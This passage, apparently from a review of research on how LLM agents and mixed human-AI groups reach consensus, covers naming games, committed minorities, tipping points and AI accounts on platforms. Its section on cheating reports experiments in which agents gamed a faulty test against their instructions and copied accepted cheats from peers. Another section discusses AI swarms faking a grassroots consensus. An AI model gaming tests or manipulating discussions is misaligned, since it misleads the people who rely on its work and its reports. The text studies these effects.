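This test is lenient because, with five agents, the researchers could choose 20 weights freely to reproduce 95 scores, and many of those scores carry little information once the agents agree. A good fit shows that some set of weights describes the discussion, but weights known in advance might not have predicted the final opinion.

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) set the weights beforehand. They stored each of the 20 agents' beliefs as a number outside the language model. The model turned this number into a comment, a second model scored the comment, and a fixed formula updated the listeners' beliefs. When some agents were stubborn, the final beliefs matched the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Much of this fit comes from the design, because the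 formula is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule.

The language model could still distort the outcome when all the agents were easy to influence. Their average belief started at 0.50 and should have stayed there. It did in groups using GPT-5.4, but it settled at 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. In each exchange, the text slightly misrepresented the speaker's belief. For the last two models, the errors mostly pointed in one direction, so they accumulated.

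In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, groups of 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed real topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, and the model itself updated each agent's opinion. The DeGroot rule correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, against or neutral in 32 per cent of cases, about as often as random guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to end up in favour of it.

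The DeGroot rule did predict how quickly the agents came to agree. Disagreement under the rule halves about every

ln 2 / (−ln q)

rounds, where q is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the influence matrix. This number is closer to 1 in networks where differences take longer to fade. In the earlier example of three people in a line, q is 0.5 and disagreement halves every round. The AI groups' measured halving times closely followed this formula.

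Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, directly measured how eight small open models update their confidence in a claim. Each test gave a model its own earlier confidence and another agent's, then recorded its new confidence. If the model averaged the two values, with any weights, the result would lie between them or equal one of them. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 per cent of updates fell outside this range, although part of the movement was drift that also occurred without any message.

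Dhayalkar then used the measured rules to simulate populations of 10,000 agents on 27 networks. A network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average opinion. This is only weak evidence against averaging, because under the DeGroot rule connectivity affects how fast agents agree but does not affect the final average when all agents have equal influence. The starting opinions provide stronger evidence. Under the same rule with equal influence, raising the starting average by 10 points would raise the final average by 10 points, but in the simulations the final average rose by less than 5 points for seven of the eight models. Changing only the style of the messages, for instance from hedged to assertive, also changed the outcome. Real groups of 12 agents showed a similar pattern on false claims, where changing the network moved the final confidence by at most 11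 percentage points and changing the model moved it by up to 82.

A small addition to the DeGroot rule can reconcile many of these results. Suppose a language model has a default position d on a topic, and every agent gives this default a weight of κ in each round:

p(t+1) = (1 − κ)Tp(t) + κd.

This is the earlier equation for a fixed source that reaches everyone, except that the source is now part of every agent. The network still determines how fast the agents agree with one another, but they eventually agree on d for any κ above 0. If κ is 0.05 and all agents have equal influence, the starting average still has a weight of 36 per cent after 20 rounds, but less than 2 per cent after 80. Researchers could therefore find that starting opinions matter in a short experiment but hardly matter in a long one with the same model.

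In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements, and estimated how much each agent moved towards its partner's view and how much towards the model's default view. The default had the larger effect in most of the six models. When they trained one model further on messages that took a particular view of climate change, its default shifted towards that view. The effects of the partner and the default both weakened after the first exchanges, so a constant κ is a simplification.

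The choice of topic probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. A model has no strong default view of an invented person called Noah, but it may well have one of Bitcoin. The extreme outcomes in the political discussions are harder to explain this way. In 21 runs, all 25 agents finished at the same end of the scale, which a pull towards a moderate default would not produce. Agents could end up there if they copied the more common view instead of averaging.

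### Conventions and majorities

A convention is a way of speaking or acting that members of a group follow because others do. Researchers use naming games to study how conventions form. In these games, agents meet in pairs and each choose a name for the same thing. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran such games with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. The agents received a payoff for each round and could see their earlier games.

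Whole populations of agents settled on one name without central direction, but they did not choose it at random. In tests with two possible names, M beat Q, X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs of each test. F beat J in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance. When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A from the start and the population adopted it.

A population can turn a slight preference into a near-certain outcome if its members follow majorities strongly enough. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia measured how likely an agent is to choose an option that others favour. They found that one formula describes all the advanced models they tested:

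P = ½[tanh(Jm) + 1].

Here m is the option's lead, its share of the group minus the share of the alternative, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. J is the majority force. If every agent updates this way, a small lead is multiplied by about J in every round, so it grows when J is above 1 and shrinks away when J is below 1. At J = 1.5, a split of 55 to 45 grows until about 93 per cent of agents make the same choice. At J = 0.8, the population returns to an even split.

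AI agents' tendency to follow the majority usually weakens as groups get larger, and a group that is too large splits into factions. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the strongest models stay coordinated in groups of more than a thousand, whereas informal human groups typically break apart at a few hundred. The comparison is loose because the preprint's human benchmark of about 200 comes from the number of personal relationships people can maintain. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that perception limits the size of AI groups, because agents have more trouble detecting a narrow majority in a longer list of opinions. If that is right, showing agents the vote count instead of the list might remove the limit.

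Agents can agree completely on a wrong decision, as AlphaGalileo warns in *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a notice about the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Testing one agent also does not reliably reveal what a group will choose. Fadel and colleagues summarise Flint et al. (2026), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, as showing that interaction can magnify, create or overturn individual biases, depending on the size of the group.

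Real systems often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built populations of 24 agents, with equal numbers running a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each agent began with a memory full of a meaningless five-letter label unique to its model. In every step, one randomly chosen agent said a label, and another added it to its memory. The strongest model's label won most often in all seven families tested. In populations that mixed only two models, the stronger one won 67 per cent of the time in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81 per cent in Claude 5 and 83 per cent in Qwen 3.5.

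The labels had no meaning, so better knowledge cannot explain these wins. Minegishi and colleagues found that larger models more consistently repeat the majority label in their memory, and that other agents' labels have less effect on their choice of label. Similarly, in the DeGroot model, people who give less weight to others' opinions have more influence. When three models of similar size from different families played together, none had a clear advantage.

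### Committed agents among AI agents

Under the DeGroot rule, a few committed agents who share a view eventually bring a connected population round to it, just as a fixed source does. In Dhayalkar's simulations, up to 10 per cent of agents were committed, with their confidence in a claim fixed at 0.95. If ordinary agents gave half their weight to one randomly chosen neighbour, plain averaging would close about four-fifths of the gap between the population's average confidence and 0.95 in the 30 rounds simulated. The average actually moved by at most 0.15.

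The committed agents reduced agreement. For one model, the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 91 to 17 per cent, and for another from 100 to 0 per cent. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn AI agents divide a population more than they persuade it. The measure may exaggerate this effect. A run counted as a consensus if the standard deviation of opinions was below 0.12. If the calculation includes the committed agents, the 10 per cent fixed at 0.95 would push the standard deviation over that limit even when all the other agents agreed, provided they agreed on a value below 0.55.

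In the experiment by Akbar and colleagues, raising the share of committed agents from 5 to 40 per cent moved the other agents' opinions smoothly towards the minority's, with no tipping point, but the formula that updated the agents' beliefs could not have produced one. Akbar and colleagues cite the naming games by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli as a case where a committed minority did tip an AI population.

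Agents that follow majorities can behave very differently from agents that average. Suppose the majority force is 1.5 and nearly everyone uses name A. If 8 per cent of the agents are committed to name B, about 83 per cent of the others keep using A. If 10 per cent are committed to B, A's lead shrinks each round until it reverses, and about 93 per cent of the others end up using B. So the finding that committed agents rarely win applies to opinions on a sliding scale in small models and may not hold for conventions.

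### Copying outside the laboratory

Most evidence about AI agents outside the laboratory comes from platforms built for them, such as Moltbook, a social network without human members. A small public wiki that was not built for AI agents provides a more detailed record of influence, because it preserves both what the agents wrote and what they could have read beforehand. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit the wiki and began leaving one another answers to timed questions. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames that had taken part.

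The agents copied in proportion to what was visible. If a page took up a fifth of the list of recent edits, a newcomer had about a one-in-five chance of choosing it. Agents also built their names by reusing pieces of recent names, such as "Helper" and "Scout". The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces, only 256 of them distinct. A simulation closely reproduced this pattern when its agents copied 93 per cent of the pieces at random from the last 30 names and invented the rest. As in the voter model, the simulated agents don't prefer any variant, so some pieces become common by luck.

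Agents also tended to follow the wording already on a page, such as whether the fourth question was written "R4" or "#4". When the page and recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time. This made individual pages consistent but left differences between them. Agents with the same training may also write alike without copying. De Marzo and colleagues found that this effect of training mattered more for capital letters and number formats than for terms invented on the wiki. The evidence for copying is observational, because the records do not show which text each agent read.

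### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that varied what 20,111 agents saw. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test, but agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

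Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, which was not labelled as passing or failing. One agent had instructions to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

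Agents with cheating neighbours might differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison within the networks does not prove influence by itself. The causal evidence comes from the experiments that changed only the record. In one of them, a single accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters among agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna from 44 to 96 per cent, and three accepted cheats raised it to 100 per cent. In a threshold model, most of these agents would switch after one contact, like the easily influenced people on whom Watts and Dodds's large cascades depend.

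Both approval and imitation seem to matter. Agents copied a cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, and some cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The cheat also showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw those cheats cheated too.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, however, of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12 per cent of agents in the networks were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without the warnings. In smaller teams, 82 per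 cent of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

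## How the share of AI agents changes what a group agrees on

AI agents also join groups that include people, such as online forums and team chats. One agent in such a group often has no more reach than one person, so the agents' effect depends on how many there are and how readily they change position. In some models of how groups reach agreement, each extra agent shifts the outcome a little. In others, extra agents change almost nothing until they pass a certain share of the group, and then nearly everyone switches.

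### Committed agents on both sides

Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, worked out what happens when each of two opinions has committed agents. Everyone else follows the voter model and can copy anyone in the group, including the committed agents.

Let z_A and z_B be the numbers of committed agents for A and B. Let S be the number of ordinary members, of whom n currently hold A. Switches from B to A happen at a rate proportional to (S − n)(n + z_A), which is the number of people who can switch times the number from whom they can copy A. Switches from A to B happen at a rate proportional to n(S − n + z_B). The two rates balance when (S − n)z_A = nz_B, which gives

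n/S = z_A / (z_A + z_B).

With 100 agents committed to A and 20 to B, A's long-run share averages 83 per cent, whether the group has a thousand ordinary members or a million. This is because ordinary members only pass opinions on, so in the long run every opinion in circulation comes originally from a committed agent, whose own opinion never changes.

The size of the group does affect how long this takes. Suppose each member gets, on average, one chance per round to copy somebody. In a population of 1,000 that includes the 120 committed agents, the distance to the long-run average halves about every 6 rounds. In a population of a million with the same 120 agents, it halves about every 5,800 rounds.

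A's share fluctuates around its average of 83 per cent. Mobilia and colleagues found that the size of these swings depends on the number of committed agents, not on the size of the group. In a large population with 100 agents committed to A and 20 to the other opinion, A's share is typically about 3 points from the average. With 10 and 2, the average is the same, but the typical swing is about 10 points. With one committed agent on each side, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

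If both sides add the same large number of AI agents, the formula implies that the difference between their numbers of committed people hardly matters. Suppose 40 people are committed to A and 20 to B, so that A's share of the group averages two-thirds. If each side adds 1,000 AI agents, the numbers become 1,040 and 1,020, and A's average share falls to 50.5 per cent.

### Tipping points

Being in a minority has no disadvantage in the voter model, but it does with a convention such as a word, which is of little use if others do not know it. As a result, a small committed group may have almost no effect, while a slightly larger one may get everyone to adopt its convention.

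*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a naming game in which people can know two names, A and B, at once. In each step, a speaker says one of the names they know to a random listener. If the listener doesn't know that name, they add it to their list. If they do, both players drop the other name. At the start, everyone uses B except for a committed minority that always uses A. In a very large, fully mixed population, everyone ends up with A if the minority is above a tipping point of 9.8 per cent. Just below it, about 65 per cent of the population still know only B. In a finite group, a smaller minority also converts everyone eventually, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the group.

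*The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports that the share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention in naming games ranges from 10 to 40 per cent when people differ in how committed they are. Theory alone therefore gives only a rough idea of the share needed in a real group.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a committed minority must be to change a convention among people. They divided 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Once a whole group used one name, the researchers introduced a minority that always used another. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes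 the members of this minority as computer bots, while the original paper calls them confederates. A simple program could do their task, since they only had to repeat one name.

Committed minorities of up to 21 per cent of their group failed, and those of 25 per cent or more succeeded. In the five groups where the minority failed, an average of 6 per cent of the other participants used the new name at the end. In the five where it succeeded, most of the other participants did, and the share was between 72 and 100 per cent in groups with minorities of 25 to 27 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the minority that failed.

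The threshold depends on how much people remember. Centola and colleagues assume that each player recalls about 12 recent partners and uses the name most likely to match the next partner's. In a simplified version, players use whichever name was more common among their last 12 partners and break ties at random. If 20 per cent of the group always says the new name, fewer than 2 per cent of the others use it at any time, because seven of a player's last 12 partners rarely use it. Each person who switches makes the others slightly more likely to switch. When the share who always say the new name reaches about 24 per cent, each switch leads to enough others that the old name falls out of use.

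Centola and colleagues do not expect a threshold of 25 per cent to apply everywhere. The threshold is lower when people have shorter memories and higher when they are attached to the old convention, although attachment raises it only slightly in their model. People who like to follow trends also matter. In simulations from *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a new option never spread when the committed minority was below 19 per cent, and always spread quickly when it was above 25 per cent. Between these values, the outcome depended on how many of the other people were willing to explore.

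Tipping points can disappear if the old convention has committed supporters too. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* reports that a network can tip suddenly only while the group committed to the old convention is below a critical size. Above that size, adding agents committed to the new convention increases its support gradually, as in the voter model. A habit that people follow only because others do is therefore more prone to sudden change than a belief with firm supporters on both sides.

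### People and AI agents describing one shape

The agents in these models and experiments never change position, but AI agents based on language models adapt to their partners. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the share of such agents affects what a group agrees on in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*.

Groups of 24 players took part in 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, random pairs looked at the same abstract figure, a tangram made of seven flat pieces, and each player wrote one English sentence about it. The players then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. This score determined the human players' pay. The AI agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images, and were told to maximise the same score. The human players came from universities in China. They knew that any partner might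 be an AI agent, but not how many agents were in the group.

Of the 127 people in the experiment, 79 were in the five groups across which the share of agents varied. Agreement in the table is the average similarity of the players' final sentences, where 1 would mean that every sentence had the same meaning.

| Share of AI agents | People | AI agents | Final agreement | Difference from the all-human group |
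|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The groups with three and with 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on very different descriptions. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. A language model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each description compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18. People in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the description their group had settled on.

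It took a smaller share of AI agents to influence a group's words than to influence its ideas. For every word that survived to the end, Chen and colleagues counted who had used it in the first three rounds after it appeared. They corrected for the number of people and agents, so a score of 50 per cent means that an agent contributed as much as a person. In the group with eight agents, the agents' score for words was 61 per cent, which means that each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as a person. Their score for clusters of descriptions with similar content was only about 36 per cent. With 18 agents, the score for content was 100 per cent.

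### Why steady agents pull a group towards them

The agents began with similar descriptions because they were all copies of one model, while the people began with more varied ones. During the first 20 rounds, the agents also moved less towards their partners' wording than the people did. Adjusting less seems to have given the agents more influence, as it does in the DeGroot model. Eight agents with nearly the same description acted as a bloc, though a less rigid one than a committed minority.

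When a group had three agents, they seemed to adapt to the people more than the people did to them, although three are too few for a reliable comparison. In groups with eight or more, people moved significantly further towards the agents' original wording than the agents did towards the people's.

Part of the dip in agreement comes from how Chen and colleagues measured it. If people settled on one description and agents on another, average similarity would fall as the share of mixed pairs rose. Mixed pairs make up 23 per cent of all possible pairs with three agents, 46 per cent with eight, 52 per cent with 12 and 39 per cent with 18. Agreement would therefore be lowest near an even split, even if people and agents had no effect on each other. But agreement was lower with eight agents than with 12, so the share of mixed pairs cannot explain the whole pattern.

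Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with eight agents and 16 people to test the role of steadiness. In one, they told the agents to keep their own wording. Agreement fell by a further 9.6 per cent, and the agents' influence on content rose sharply relative to their influence on words. In another, they told the agents to imitate their partners. Agreement stayed about the same, and the agents' relative influence on content fell.

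The last of these groups used a smaller model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. Agreement rose to 0.725, slightly above that of the all-human group. According to Chen and colleagues, this happened because the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, which left the people free to converge among themselves. If so, the share of AI agents needed to disrupt a group depends on the model and could change with each new one.

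### Resistance to partners who seem artificial

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds. They guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI agent, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Ratings were almost half a point lower for partners they thought were AI, after allowing for how similar the descriptions were. Ratings were higher for descriptions close to the group's average.

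In the group with 18 agents, participants were 0.9 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. Chen and colleagues suggest that pressure to conform overcomes resistance once the agents' wording has become the norm. But this reversal comes from only six people. The belief that a partner was artificial also may not have caused the reluctance in the other groups. Participants may have guessed "AI" when a description seemed strange, and they might have rejected a strange description from anybody.

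The small number of groups also limits the main result. Judging by the numbers of participants, Chen and colleagues ran one group at each share. The 24 members of a group influence one another, so they are not 24 separate tests. Two all-human groups might also differ by 8 per cent, and the experiment had no second all-human group for comparison. The drop in agreement at a one-third share of AI agents is better supported, because it appeared in three separate groups with the larger model, including those with instructions to imitate or to persist. All the groups described the same figure, and all the AI agents used models from one family.

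### Opinions on a grid

Another experiment with equal numbers of people and AI agents found less division in the mixed group. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a 5×5 grid of positions. Each position began with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position and read its previous statement and those of its neighbours. The participant chose the statement the group would most likely agree with, then revised it to fit the group's views better.

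One network had 200 human participants over the eight rounds. A mixed network had 100 people and 100 responses from xAI's Grok-4-Fast, and nobody knew which statements came from AI. The researchers scored each final statement as 1 (for), −1 (against) or 0 (neutral or mixed), and measured polarisation as the variance of these scores. An even split between the two sides would give a value of 1. Polarisation ended at 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in the mixed one, while networks of only AI agents averaged 0.36. Statements against the claim disappeared from the mixed network, which partly explains its low score.

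Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and call their results preliminary. They ran the AI-only network 21 times, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average, 0.22 to 0.49, implies that individual runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3. If the human and mixed networks vary as much from run to run, the difference of 0.25 between them could easily be chance.

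The instructions also affected the result. AI-only networks ended at 0.36 when the researchers asked agents for the group's likely view, and at 0.57 when they asked for the agents' own opinion. This may help explain the contrast with Chen's even group, where agreement fell. Gaubert's participants were explicitly looking for common ground, and each contributed only once, so they had no earlier wording of their own to defend. Two statements can also count as agreement on red meat even if they use quite different words.

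### When unpredictable agents help

Steadiness gave the agents influence in the description game, but some group problems require the opposite. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) distinguishes coordination from cooperation. In coordination, members align on a common choice, such as a shared name, or on complementary choices, such as a timetable in which no two classes use the same room at the same time. In cooperation, members give something up for a collective benefit.

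Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave networks of 20 players five minutes to choose among three colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. In some networks, simple bots replaced three of the people. The bots normally picked the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbours.

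When the bots had the best-connected positions and chose a random colour 10 per cent of the time, the median time to a solution fell from 232 to 103 seconds. The players solved 17 of 20 games with these bots and 20 of 30 without bots. Bots that never chose at random, or did so 30 per cent of the time, did not help significantly.

A group can get stuck when every player has made the best choice given their neighbours' colours but a conflict remains. Someone then has to make a choice that looks worse locally before the network can find a solution. Bots that chose at random 10 per cent of the time made such choices, and also made the well-connected people around them more willing to experiment. The benefit persisted in another experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots. These bots followed a few fixed rules and did not use language, so the result may not extend to agents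 that can argue for a solution.

### AI agents in public-goods games

In a public-goods game, everyone gains if all contribute to a shared account, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people in a group with one scripted bot for ten rounds. Each player received 100 tokens per round. The researchers multiplied all contributions by 1.5 and divided the total equally among the four players, so a player got back only 37.5 tokens for every 100 they gave.

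Half of the conditions described the bot as a person and the other half as an AI. In the final sample of 236 people, average contributions under the two labels differed by no more than 5 tokens. It also made no significant difference whether the bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. So a fully committed member did not change what the others did, even though it made up a quarter of the group. However, players saw only the group's total contribution and could not tell what the bot had given, whereas each player in the naming experiment saw which name a partner had used.

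AI can also affect cooperation without being a member of the group. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants to 1,283 people who played repeated games in small groups, where a group succeeded only if its members contributed enough. Messages in favour of cooperation, adapted to each player's attitude to sharing, raised contributions and success rates, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Messages that excused selfish behaviour had a larger and longer-lasting effect. It may have lasted longer because selfish behaviour already benefited each player individually.

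Changing who plays with whom may raise cooperation more than adding players who set a good example. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots intervened in how 1,024 people in 64 networks chose partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent by the end of the game. In the DeGroot model, intervening in partner choice would amount to changing the influence matrix rather than adding another opinion.

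*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that an intermediate share of AI agents, placed at random in a network, best promotes cooperation. In Chen's description game, agreement was lowest at intermediate shares, so the best share for cooperation may be the worst for agreement.

### AI accounts on open platforms

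In an experiment, the researchers fix the share of AI agents, and in most of these games each member has the same chance to be heard. On social media, anyone may be able to open several accounts, and some posts reach far more people than others. Accounts with AI-written posts could make a minority look like a majority. Chen and colleagues connect their findings to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues. The worry is that coordinated groups of AI agents could fake a grassroots consensus and steer a discussion without the participants noticing.

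The idea of hiring a committed minority is older than language models. In 2018, Centola and colleagues cited research on China's "50 Cent Party", people whom the government reportedly gave incentives to post anonymously on sites such as Weibo. According to that research, they tried to draw attention to national pride and away from shared grievances. AI might make it cheaper to enlarge such a group.

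How large the minority appears depends on views as well as accounts. Let f be the share of accounts that AI runs, and let v be the number of views an AI account gets for each view of an ordinary account. The share of AI posts among everything people see is then

vf / (vf + 1 − f).

If AI runs 2 per cent of accounts, the visible share depends on v as follows.

| Views of an AI account relative to an ordinary one (v) | Share of what people see |
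|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 20 | 29% |

The same number of AI accounts could therefore go almost unseen or exceed the threshold in Centola's experiment. Researchers can learn little about the influence of these accounts by counting them or their posts unless they also know who saw the posts.

Sceptics have a good case if most AI accounts have few followers and few views. In the voter model, a committed agent's effect is proportional to how often others copy it. A thousand accounts that each get a hundredth of an ordinary person's views would have no more effect than ten committed people. Some viewers would also already agree, so their opinions would not change. The hidden persuasive assistant in the eight-week experiment also had little effect, partly because its subject rarely came up.

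The laboratory thresholds are also a poor guide to political opinion. Centola's participants lost money when they failed to match a partner, and they had no attachment to any particular name for a face. Someone who disagrees with most posts about immigration loses no money by doing so and may have held that view for decades. According to *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, committed people on both sides would also remove the tipping point. AI accounts are therefore more likely to tip a group on something its members care little about but want to agree on, such as a new word or the tone of a forum.

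AI accounts can matter more in some groups than their average share across a platform suggests. Ten such accounts are negligible among a million users, but they would be a quarter of a discussion group with 40 active members. If that group has no firm view yet, the accounts could settle what it treats as normal, and members might carry that norm to other groups.

Labels that identify AI accounts might offer some protection. Chen and colleagues argue that hiding an agent's identity suppresses people's resistance to it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people cooperated more with bots than with human partners, until the researchers disclosed that the bots were bots. But labels do not always change behaviour. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 participants played a repeated game in which they could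 cooperate with a partner or exploit them. When players could chat first, people cooperated with a partner they knew to be GPT-5.2 at least as much as with a human one. Labelling also made no detectable difference in Mutzner's public-goods game, where nobody could see what the AI player had contributed. On a platform, each post has a visible author, so readers can at least use labels to identify which posts to discount. Labels would help less once people began repeating an AI account's words under their own names.

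## What people take over from AI

Most of the opinion shifts in the persuasion experiments faded within weeks or months. A word or technique can last much longer if the people who learned it from an AI system pass it on, because later learners no longer need the AI system. The change is cultural only if people pass it on in this way. If users picked up a word only from a chatbot and never from each other, the word would disappear once the chatbot stopped using it.

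### Machine culture

Machine culture is culture that machines generate, pass on or select. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), the first full statement of the idea, applies the concepts of variation, transmission and selection to AI systems.

Machines add variation by recombining what people have made or by exploring on their own. An image generator that draws an armchair in the shape of an avocado combines two familiar things. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It used no human games, so it could find strategies outside human tradition.

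Chatbots transmit culture when people learn from them as they would from a teacher. They usually compose new answers instead of repeating stored text, so they can alter what they pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues expect chatbots to help preserve some knowledge, including endangered languages, but also to erode the speech of communities that are poorly represented in training data.

Recommender systems select among cultural variants by choosing which posts, songs or products each user sees. People also select among machines when they rate a chatbot's answers or choose one company's model over another's. Machines that learn mainly from machine-made content may even select for one another.

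The framework sorts possible effects but does not predict their size. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of effects tentative and name measurement as a major open problem. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) add in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that researchers now measure culture with the same kind of model that is changing it, which complicates measurement.

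### When a variant can do without the machine

The earlier formula for biased transmission, with p as variant A's share and B as learners' preference for it, can include an AI system. Suppose the system converts a share m of the remaining people in each generation, in addition to those who learn A from other people. Then

p′ = p + Bp(1 − p) + m(1 − p).

The table shows what happens when m is 0.02, and what happens if the AI system stops promoting A when 20 per cent of people use it.

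| Preference B | While the AI system promotes A | After it stops at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | A levels off at 20% | A's share halves in about 8 generations and A eventually disappears |
| 0 | Everyone eventually uses A | A stays near 20%, apart from chance |
| 0.1 | Everyone uses A sooner | A reaches half the population in about 14 generations and continues to spread |

Researchers could not distinguish these cases from a survey that found A at 20 per cent. To do that, they have to follow the variant after its source is gone, or look for it among people who never had contact with the source.

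### The words ChatGPT prefers

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people have begun to talk more like ChatGPT. The July 2026 version uses podcasts published up to that April.

The researchers had GPT models edit human-written texts and compared how often each word appeared before and after editing. Words such as "delve", "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" became much more common. The team then looked for these words in speech, because a writer can paste a chatbot's text without adopting its vocabulary. They started with about 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes and kept the 824,634 (737,083 hours) in which at least two people talked and a classifier judged the speech to be spontaneous.

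To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of the use of other words. They took 100 words whose use had most closely tracked that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They left out words that GPT models overuse or avoid, and also the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because speakers might use "delve" in place of those. They chose the weights so that the average matched the use of "delve" before the release, and kept them unchanged afterwards. If the average predicts that 1 per cent of episodes will contain "delve" and 1.44 per cent do, the estimated effect is a 44 per cent increase.

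Yakura and colleagues found that 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was more common than predicted in science and technology podcasts (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase was 22 to 63 per cent). The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts but only 9 per cent in a sample of all categories, and in sports podcasts the word was slightly less common than predicted. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. Two of the other eight clearly declined.

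### What a synthetic control rules out

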